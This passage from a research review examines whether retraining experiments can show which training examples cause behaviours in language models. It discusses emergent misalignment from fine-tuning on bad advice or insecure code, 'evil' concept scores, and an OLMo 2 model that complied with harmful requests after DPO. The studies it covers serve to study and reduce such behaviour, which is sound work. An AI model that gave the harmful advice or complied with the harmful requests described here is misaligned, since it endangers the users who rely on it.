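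The losses of a model with 57 million parameters correlated strongly with those of the 760-million-parameter model, although the small one had used 175 times less compute. This held even on some tests where the small model's accuracy was no better than guessing, so a small model's loss can be informative before the model can do the task. At 370 times less compute, the correlation was still high on four of the six test sets but weaker on SQuAD and TriviaQA, which both test question answering. For single test items, the match was good for most of HellaSwag, a test of choosing plausible endings, but worse for SQuAD.

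This evidence comes from replacing the whole training set rather than a small group of documents like the 50 about Tolbeck. Datasets as different as Wikipedia and web text produce large differences in loss, which are much easier to reproduce in a model of another size than the effect of a few documents. A high correlation also doesn't mean the effect is equally large in both models.

Khaddaj and colleagues tested attribution to individual training examples only in image classifiers. They computed TRAK scores from small models and used them to predict how the largest model's loss would change when it was trained on random subsets of the data. On ImageNet, the correlation between predicted and actual losses was low even with scores from the largest model (0.21), and it was only slightly lower (0.19) with scores from models up to 1,000 times smaller.

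Small models can also give misleading results if their training settings are wrong. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compared a web dataset with a more strictly deduplicated version. A 125-million-parameter model did better with the original dataset at one learning rate and with the stricter version at a slightly higher one.

A single training step shows how this can happen. If g is the gradient on the training data, g_val the gradient on the test data, H the curvature of the test loss and η the learning rate, the step changes the test loss by about

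−η · (g_val · g) + (η²/2) · gᵀHg

Suppose dataset A has a gradient product of 1.0 and a curvature term gᵀHg of 10, while dataset B has 0.8 and 4. At a learning rate of 0.01, A lowers the loss more than B (0.0095 versus 0.0078), but at 0.1, B lowers it more than A (0.06 versus 0.05).

Wang and colleagues therefore recommend training the small models at a very low learning rate, where the first term dominates. They ranked 23 datasets using a 125-million-parameter model, then again using a 1-billion-parameter model whose settings they had tuned separately for each dataset. The two rankings matched poorly when the small model was trained at a standard learning rate, but their rank correlation was above 0.95 when it was trained at a very low one.

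This is useful for choosing a dataset but risky for testing attribution, because the first term is the same gradient product that the simplest attribution methods compute. Results from small models trained at a very low learning rate would therefore tend to match those methods' predictions, even if results from a model trained at a normal rate didn't. An experimenter who wants to find out what documents did in a real training run should keep that run's learning rate as far as possible.

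The OLMo 2 experiments provide a rough check on small groups of documents. Replacing the documents BM25 selected lowered accuracy in both models on all three exams, but by different amounts. Accuracy on MMLU fell 13.8 points for the smaller model and 38.0 for the larger, while on SciQ it fell 41.5 and 30.0 points, respectively. The two models had different questions and replayed different stretches of training, so size may not be the reason for the difference. Hubble's planted biographies suggest that a small model may also show no effect from documents that do influence a larger one. Experimenters who want to draw conclusions about a large model should first train at several smaller sizes and check whether the effect grows, shrinks or changes sign.

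## What has retraining shown about broad behaviour such as misalignment?

A fact such as Tolbeck's granite has a right answer and a list of documents that state it. No single document contains a broad behaviour, such as a tendency to give harmful advice, so the experimenter has no such list of documents to recover or replace. The behaviour also has no right answer to check against, and the model gives harmful answers only some of the time, so the experimenter must collect many answers and have a person or another model judge each one. The documents responsible may also be about a different topic from the harmful answers.

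### Emergent misalignment

Betley, Tan and colleagues reported a case of this last problem in 2025, which they called emergent misalignment. Models they fine-tuned on code with security flaws gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, produced the same effect with wrong advice about cars, careers and education. One possible explanation is that models learn a harmful persona in pretraining, and that strengthening it is an easy way for fine-tuning to lower the loss on bad examples.

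Two comparisons that Paulo and colleagues cite suggest that the bad content matters, not just the extra training. Harmless versions of the same datasets did not cause comparable misalignment, and insecure code did not either when the training prompts explained that it was for educational purposes. Both comparisons are close to matched controls, but they test a whole dataset at once, so they can't show which of its thousands of examples matter most.

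### Measuring a rate

Paulo and colleagues asked each model 44 questions and collected ten answers to each. Some questions were about emergencies, such as a pan of burning oil, and others were about relationships or the model's views on humans. Another model, Qwen 3 32B, scored each answer from 0 (misaligned) to 9 (aligned), and a score below 3 counted as misaligned. The original model, OLMo 3 7B, gave answers scored as aligned more than 95% of the time. After fine-tuning on wrong career advice, it gave misaligned answers about 45% of the time.

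With 440 answers, a 45% rate of misaligned answers has a standard error of about 2.4 percentage points from sampling alone. The difference between two such rates has a standard error of about 3.4 points, so a 5-point gap between two single models could easily be due to chance. The rate also depends on the mix of questions, because the fine-tuned models gave misaligned answers more often to safety questions than to the others.

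The judge is another source of error. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues had suggested dropping a line expressing worry about the model being harmful from the judge's prompt. Paulo and colleagues dropped it, and the scores barely changed. Their judge's scores correlated at about 0.9 with GPT-4.1-mini's, though two judges can make the same mistakes.

In *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, Xiao and Aranguri (2026) had a person check 250 answers that their judge, GPT-5-mini, had labelled harmful and 250 that it had labelled clean. The person agreed with 90.6% of the labels. When harmful answers are rare, this level of agreement can still leave a large error in the measured rate. If the judge was wrong equally often in both groups, about 9% of the answers it labelled clean were harmful, and a measured rate of 7.6% would correspond to a true rate of about 16%. Comparisons between models could still be right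 if the judge makes similar errors on all of them.

Some studies report an average score instead of a rate. In *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) had a judge rate how "evil" each answer was on a scale from 0 to 100. These averages aren't comparable with the rates in the other two studies, because an average of 2 could mean that one answer in 50 scored 100 or that every answer scored 2.

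### Removing a fifth of the bad advice

Paulo and colleagues used 5,900 examples of wrong advice from each of the three fields. They built the query from ten answers to each question, weighting each answer's gradient by its score minus the average for that question. This gives aligned and misaligned answers opposite signs, which cancels features they share, such as being in English. They ranked the training examples with EK-FAC or by gradient angle, removed a fifth of them, and fine-tuned the original model again. For each condition they trained 12 models, combining four sets of starting weights for the added parameters with three data orders.

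The table shows the approximate results for career advice. WildGuard, the safety classifier from DATE-LM's toxicity task, provided a ranking by content alone.

| Fifth of the examples removed | Misalignment rate |
|---|---|
| None | 45% |
| Random | Barely changed |
| Most influential by EK-FAC | 40% |
| Least influential by EK-FAC | Almost 55% |
| Most harmful by WildGuard | No significant change |
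| Least harmful by WildGuard | 47% |

Training on the full dataset raised the misalignment rate by about 40 points. Removing a random fifth of the data made almost no difference, and removing the most influential fifth lowered the rate by only 5 points, because the remaining examples taught the model much the same thing. By the earlier power formula, 12 runs per condition should be enough to reliably detect a 5-point drop if the standard deviation between runs is below about 4 points.

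Removing the least influential fifth of the examples raised the rate of misalignment, but a model trained on that fifth alone still became misaligned. The direction of these examples' effect therefore depends on the control, since they increased misalignment relative to no fine-tuning but reduced it when added to the other bad advice.

Small selections of examples differed more in how much misalignment they produced. Models trained on about 295 examples (5%) had misalignment rates from about 20% to 60% depending on the selection, and a random 5% produced slightly more misalignment than the full dataset. When Paulo and colleagues repeated the selected examples to keep the number of training steps constant, the most influential 1% produced most of the misalignment, while the least influential 1% produced barely any.

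They also divided the examples into ten equal groups by predicted influence and trained separate models on each. Misalignment generally rose with predicted influence across the whole range, though not at every step. Compared with random groups of the same size, the top group raised the rate by about 20 points and the bottom group lowered it by about 20. This is better evidence for the scores than the removal test, which checks only the extremes of the ranking.

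Paulo and colleagues checked two other explanations. The first was shorter training, since removing a fifth of the data also reduces the number of training steps. Repeating some of the remaining examples to make up the missing steps hardly changed the results. The second was that the method might have found only examples tied to the evaluation questions, since the same questions were used for attribution. But rankings based on half of the questions worked about as well on the full set.

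Part of the difference may still come from how well the models learned the bad advice. Training only on the least influential fifth of the examples lowered the rate of bad answers within the training topic from about 95% to just under 80%, so those examples were less effective at producing bad advice in general, as well as misalignment elsewhere.

### The cause, or just the worst advice?

The highest-ranked career advice is blatantly wrong. One reply tells a user to explain a career gap by claiming to have worked undercover for an intelligence agency, and another suggests waiting for an invitation to lead a research team at NASA. The lowest-ranked advice tends to be just unhelpful, such as suggesting a beginner's course to an engineer with 14 years of experience. EK-FAC may simply have sorted the examples by how bad the advice was.

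To test this, Paulo and colleagues had a language model rate the examples for wrongness, potential harm, the user's vulnerability, subtlety and confidence. Wrongness and overconfidence correlated moderately with influence. But choosing training examples by these ratings changed misalignment less than choosing them by influence. A better set of ratings might have closed the gap. Paulo and colleagues say they have no convincing account of what makes an example influential.

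Here WildGuard labelled all of the bad advice unsafe, so it could rank the examples only by its confidence. Paulo and colleagues also tried an easier test, an equal mix of good and bad advice. WildGuard separated the two almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.9998 compared with 0.9171 for EK-FAC. Removing EK-FAC's top fifth still left the models slightly less misaligned than removing WildGuard's, presumably because some bad examples contributed more to misalignment than others. Models trained only on the fifth that either method ranked as safest showed no misalignment. A content classifier would therefore have cleaned this mixture nearly as well as EK-FAC, although it was worse at ranking bad examples against each other.

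Comparisons between models give the strongest evidence that the scores depend on more than content. EK-FAC and the gradient angle would produce much the same ranking for every model if they measured only how bad the advice was. Gradient-based rankings from different seeds of one model correlated at 0.75 to 0.85. Between different models, the correlations were mostly 0.3 to 0.6 for car advice and sometimes negative for career and education advice. When Paulo and colleagues retrained OLMo 3 using rankings from Qwen or Llama models, the gap between removing the most and least influential examples was generally smaller than with OLMo's own ranking.

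### Scoring documents against a concept

Kowal and colleagues worried that a query made of particular words would attract documents with similar words. Their method, Concept Influence, replaces the loss on the query with the strength of a concept in the model's internal states. They represent the concept, such as "evil", by a direction v, and measure its strength on a query q by f(q) = v · a(q), where a(q) is the model's internal state at one layer. Apart from its sign, a document's score is

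∇f(q)ᵀ · H⁻¹ · ∇L(d)

This is the influence-function formula with a new query gradient. Kowal and colleagues also simplify it to get two faster methods. They first drop the Hessian and ignore how the parameters connect the query's internal states to the document's. This leaves v · ∇ₐL(d), where ∇ₐL(d) is the gradient of the document's loss with respect to its internal state. The first method, Projection Difference, replaces that gradient with the internal state for the training reply minus the internal state for the model's own reply to the same prompt. This replacement rests on an approximate analogy, not a strict derivation. The second, Vector Filter, also drops the model's own reply and computes only v · a(d), which makes it a retrieval baseline. Scoring 1,000 examples took 57 seconds with Vector Filter, 142 with Projection Difference and 1,170 with Concept Influence.

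They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on four datasets: biased opinions, insecure code, bad medical advice and wrong solutions to maths problems. Half of each dataset was harmless. They ranked the examples, removed different shares from the top or bottom of the ranking, and retrained. Removing the top-ranked examples lowered the "evil" score substantially. For Qwen, Concept Influence did better than ordinary influence functions on all four datasets. The faster methods were competitive when the training topic was close to the test questions, but Vector Filter sometimes failed on the maths dataset.

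Training on only the top-ranked 10–20% of examples could produce a much more "evil" model than training on the full dataset. For insecure code, the average score rose at least tenfold, from about 1. But half of the full dataset was harmless, and a good ranking would put mostly bad examples in the top 20%, so much of the increase may come from leaving out the harmless half. Kowal and colleagues don't describe training on a random sample of the bad half, which would be the fair comparison. They also don't describe removing examples at random or say how many training seeds they used, so it is hard to tell how much of the difference between methods is noise.

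Because half the examples were harmless, a content classifier would probably have done well too, as WildGuard did on Paulo and colleagues' mixture. Kowal and colleagues point out that some bad examples produce more misalignment than others, which labels of good and bad can't capture. That is a fair reason to test a ranking by retraining, but to show that influence explains the difference, they would need to compare selections with the same share of bad examples.

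A test of Vector Filter on real data used OpenAssistant, a collection of conversations written by volunteers, of which 2–3% are toxic. Fine-tuning Qwen2-7B on all the English conversations raised its instruction-following score from 38 to 67, and its "evil" score from about 0.5 to 2.3 out of 100. Fine-tuning on just the 5% that Vector Filter ranked safest gave the same instruction-following score and an "evil" score of 0.8. A random 5% might also have kept most of the benefit with less of the harm, so without that comparison the result isn't evidence for the ranking.

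### A harmful behaviour nobody planted

Narrow fine-tuning can leave unusually clear traces in a model, which may make attribution look easier than it is on ordinary training data. Xiao and Aranguri avoided this problem by studying a fault that arose in the normal training of OLMo 2 7B. The model refused harmful requests but sometimes complied when they came with a harmless instruction, such as a limit of 50 words. On 120 such prompts, with 100 answers each, it gave harmful answers 7.6% of the time. The checkpoint before the last stage of training almost never did.

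That stage was direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of replies to the same prompt to make the accepted reply more likely relative to the rejected one. The data contained 378,341 pairs. Xiao and Aranguri represented each pair by a vector, the average internal state for the accepted reply minus the average for the rejected one, both computed with the earlier checkpoint. They built a probe in the same way from 150 prompts that triggered the fault, taking the average for a harmful answer minus the average for a refusal. A pair's score is the cosine of the angle between its vector and the probe.

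Like Vector Filter, the probe is a retrieval baseline. To test its ranking, Xiao and Aranguri removed the highest-scoring pairs, or swapped their accepted and rejected replies, then repeated the DPO stage. They compared the probe with random selection, LESS, and a language model that judged how much more toxic the accepted reply was than the rejected one. The table shows the percentage of harmful answers.

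| Change to the data | Random | LESS | Probe | Toxicity judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removed 3,000 pairs (0.8%) | 6.8 | 3.8 | 5.1 | 3.5 |
| Removed 12,000 (3.2%) | 8.2 | 3.1 | 3.3 | 3.9 |
| Removed 30,000 (7.9%) | 6.7 | 5.8 | 2.9 | 3.6 |
| Swapped 3,000 | 7.7 | 6.7 | 6.4 | 6.9 |
| Swapped 12,000 | 5.2 | 2.6 | 6.3 | 4.6 |
| Swapped 30,000 | 5.0 | 2.5 | 1.7 | 3.7 |

Removing 30,000 pairs chosen by the probe lowered the rate by 63%, while random removal had no consistent effect. This is strong evidence that the chosen pairs contributed to the fault. In many of the top pairs, the accepted reply complied with a harmful request and the rejected reply refused it, so training on them directly rewarded compliance.

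The evidence that the probe works better than the other methods is much weaker. Xiao and Aranguri give confidence intervals of up to half a point either way, but these cover variation between prompts, not between training runs. The original model and the three models with random removals have rates of 7.6, 6.8, 8.2 and 6.7, a standard deviation of about 0.7 points. If random removal has no effect, this is a rough estimate of the noise between runs, and the probe's lead of 0.8 points over the toxicity judge at 30,000 pairs could easily be due to that noise. The toxicity judge also did better than the probe at 3,000 pairs, so a simple content classifier would have found much of the problem. The judge cost more, at an estimated $500 to rank all the pairs, compared with $30 for the probe and $320 for LESS.

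Xiao and Aranguri suggest that the probe improves with larger selections because it captures meaning, while gradients become noisy for less similar examples. LESS did get worse between 12,000 and 30,000 removals, but it stayed level when they swapped the same numbers of pairs, which doesn't fit this explanation well.

The results for swapping also need a different baseline, because swapping 30,000 random pairs lowered the harmful rate to 5.0%. The random errors in the labels may have weakened everything that DPO taught. Swapping the pairs chosen by the probe lowered the rate to 1.7%, which is 78% below the original rate but only about 67% below the rate after random swaps.

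In another test, they identified the four language models most over-represented among the accepted replies in the top 3,000 pairs, and removed every pair containing a reply from any of them. With a variant of the probe, this lowered the rate to 1.2%, the lowest in the study. Those four models had written 92,622 accepted replies, about a quarter of the dataset. The four models picked using the toxicity judge had written 32,099, and removing their pairs gave a rate of 3.0%. The difference in rates could therefore be due to the choice of models, the amount of data removed, or both. Removing the pairs from four randomly chosen models with a similar number of replies would help to separate the two effects.

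Xiao and Aranguri acknowledge that they tested only one family of models and one behaviour. They explain that each test requires a full DPO run and that few developers publish the necessary data and checkpoints.

### Testing an internal mechanism

An experimenter can avoid the judge by measuring something inside the model. Chen, Luo and Pan (2026) studied induction heads in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*. An attention head is a component that draws information from earlier tokens, and an induction head is one that uses this information to continue repeated patterns. If "A B" appeared earlier and the current token is "A", the head makes "B" more likely. The researchers measured how strongly a head attended to the correct earlier position in repeated random sequences, which gives an exact number for each model.

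They computed influence scores using only the parameters of one head, with a query that measured how much the head promoted the correct next token. They then trained Pythia models with 14 to 160 million parameters and changed the data around the time the head forms. To delete a sample, they blocked its gradient, which left all other text in its original position. They also inserted extra copies of high-influence samples. In the smallest model, the selected samples were the top 100,000 of about a million.

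Deleting the high-influence samples delayed or weakened the heads, and adding extra copies made the heads form sooner. Random deletions and insertions had little effect. Many of the top samples were highly repetitive, such as XML code, so high scores might simply have reflected repeated phrases. Chen and colleagues tested this with control samples matched on domain, entropy (a measure of how varied the text is) and repeated two- and three-token sequences. The high-influence samples still had the strongest effect.

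They also used a language model to extract patterns from the top 2,000 samples and write programs that generate similar text. Adding this synthetic text raised the heads' final scores by 10–16% compared with no insertion. In the smallest model, it worked better than natural high-influence samples at insertions of up to 50,000, but worse at 100,000. Chen and colleagues think the synthetic text wasn't varied enough for the larger insertion.

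However, the heads eventually reached similar strength whether the researchers deleted or added the influential samples. They continued to develop even when the researchers blocked 95% of the samples during the tested period. The influential samples therefore affected when the heads formed but weren't necessary for them to form.

The same changes to the data also affected how well the models used earlier text to predict later text. Chen and colleagues take this as causal evidence that induction heads support this ability, but acknowledge that a hidden factor could explain both the heads and the ability. Repetitive text could also teach a model to use distant context in other ways, so changing the data alone can't isolate the heads' contribution.

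### Comparing the controls

Each study leaves something unexplained, depending on what it compared the selected data with.

| Study | Control | Main result | Still unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kowal and colleagues | None described for random removal | Removing top-ranked examples lowered "evil" scores | Whether separating good from bad examples would have done as well |
| Paulo and colleagues | Random removal | Misalignment fell from 45% to 40%, or rose to almost 55% | What makes some bad advice more influential |
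| Xiao and Aranguri | Random removal and random swaps | Harmful answers fell from 7.6% to 2.9% with removal | Whether the probe is better than a toxicity judge |
| Chen and colleagues | Random changes, and matched insertion | Selected text made induction heads form sooner | Whether the result extends to larger models and broad behaviour |

Removing random examples controls for the amount of data but not for what the examples contain. A matched replacement would control for content too. For the career advice, the experimenter could keep every question but rewrite the replies in the most influential fifth as good advice of the same length, then do the same for a random fifth in another set of runs. Both datasets would contain equal amounts of good and bad advice, so any difference in misalignment would come from which bad replies remained. To test whether influence reflects more than how blatantly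 wrong a reply is, the experimenter could choose the second fifth to match the first on wrongness and confidence instead of at random. None of the three behavioural studies did this.

Pretraining experiments need closer controls too. *Alignment Pretraining* used random replacements, so it can't separate any effect of stories about dangerous AI from any effect of neutral descriptions of AI. To test the stories alone, an experimenter could keep each one's plot, length and style but have the AI behave well. A second version could give the same harmful actions to a human character, to test whether it matters that the story is about an AI.
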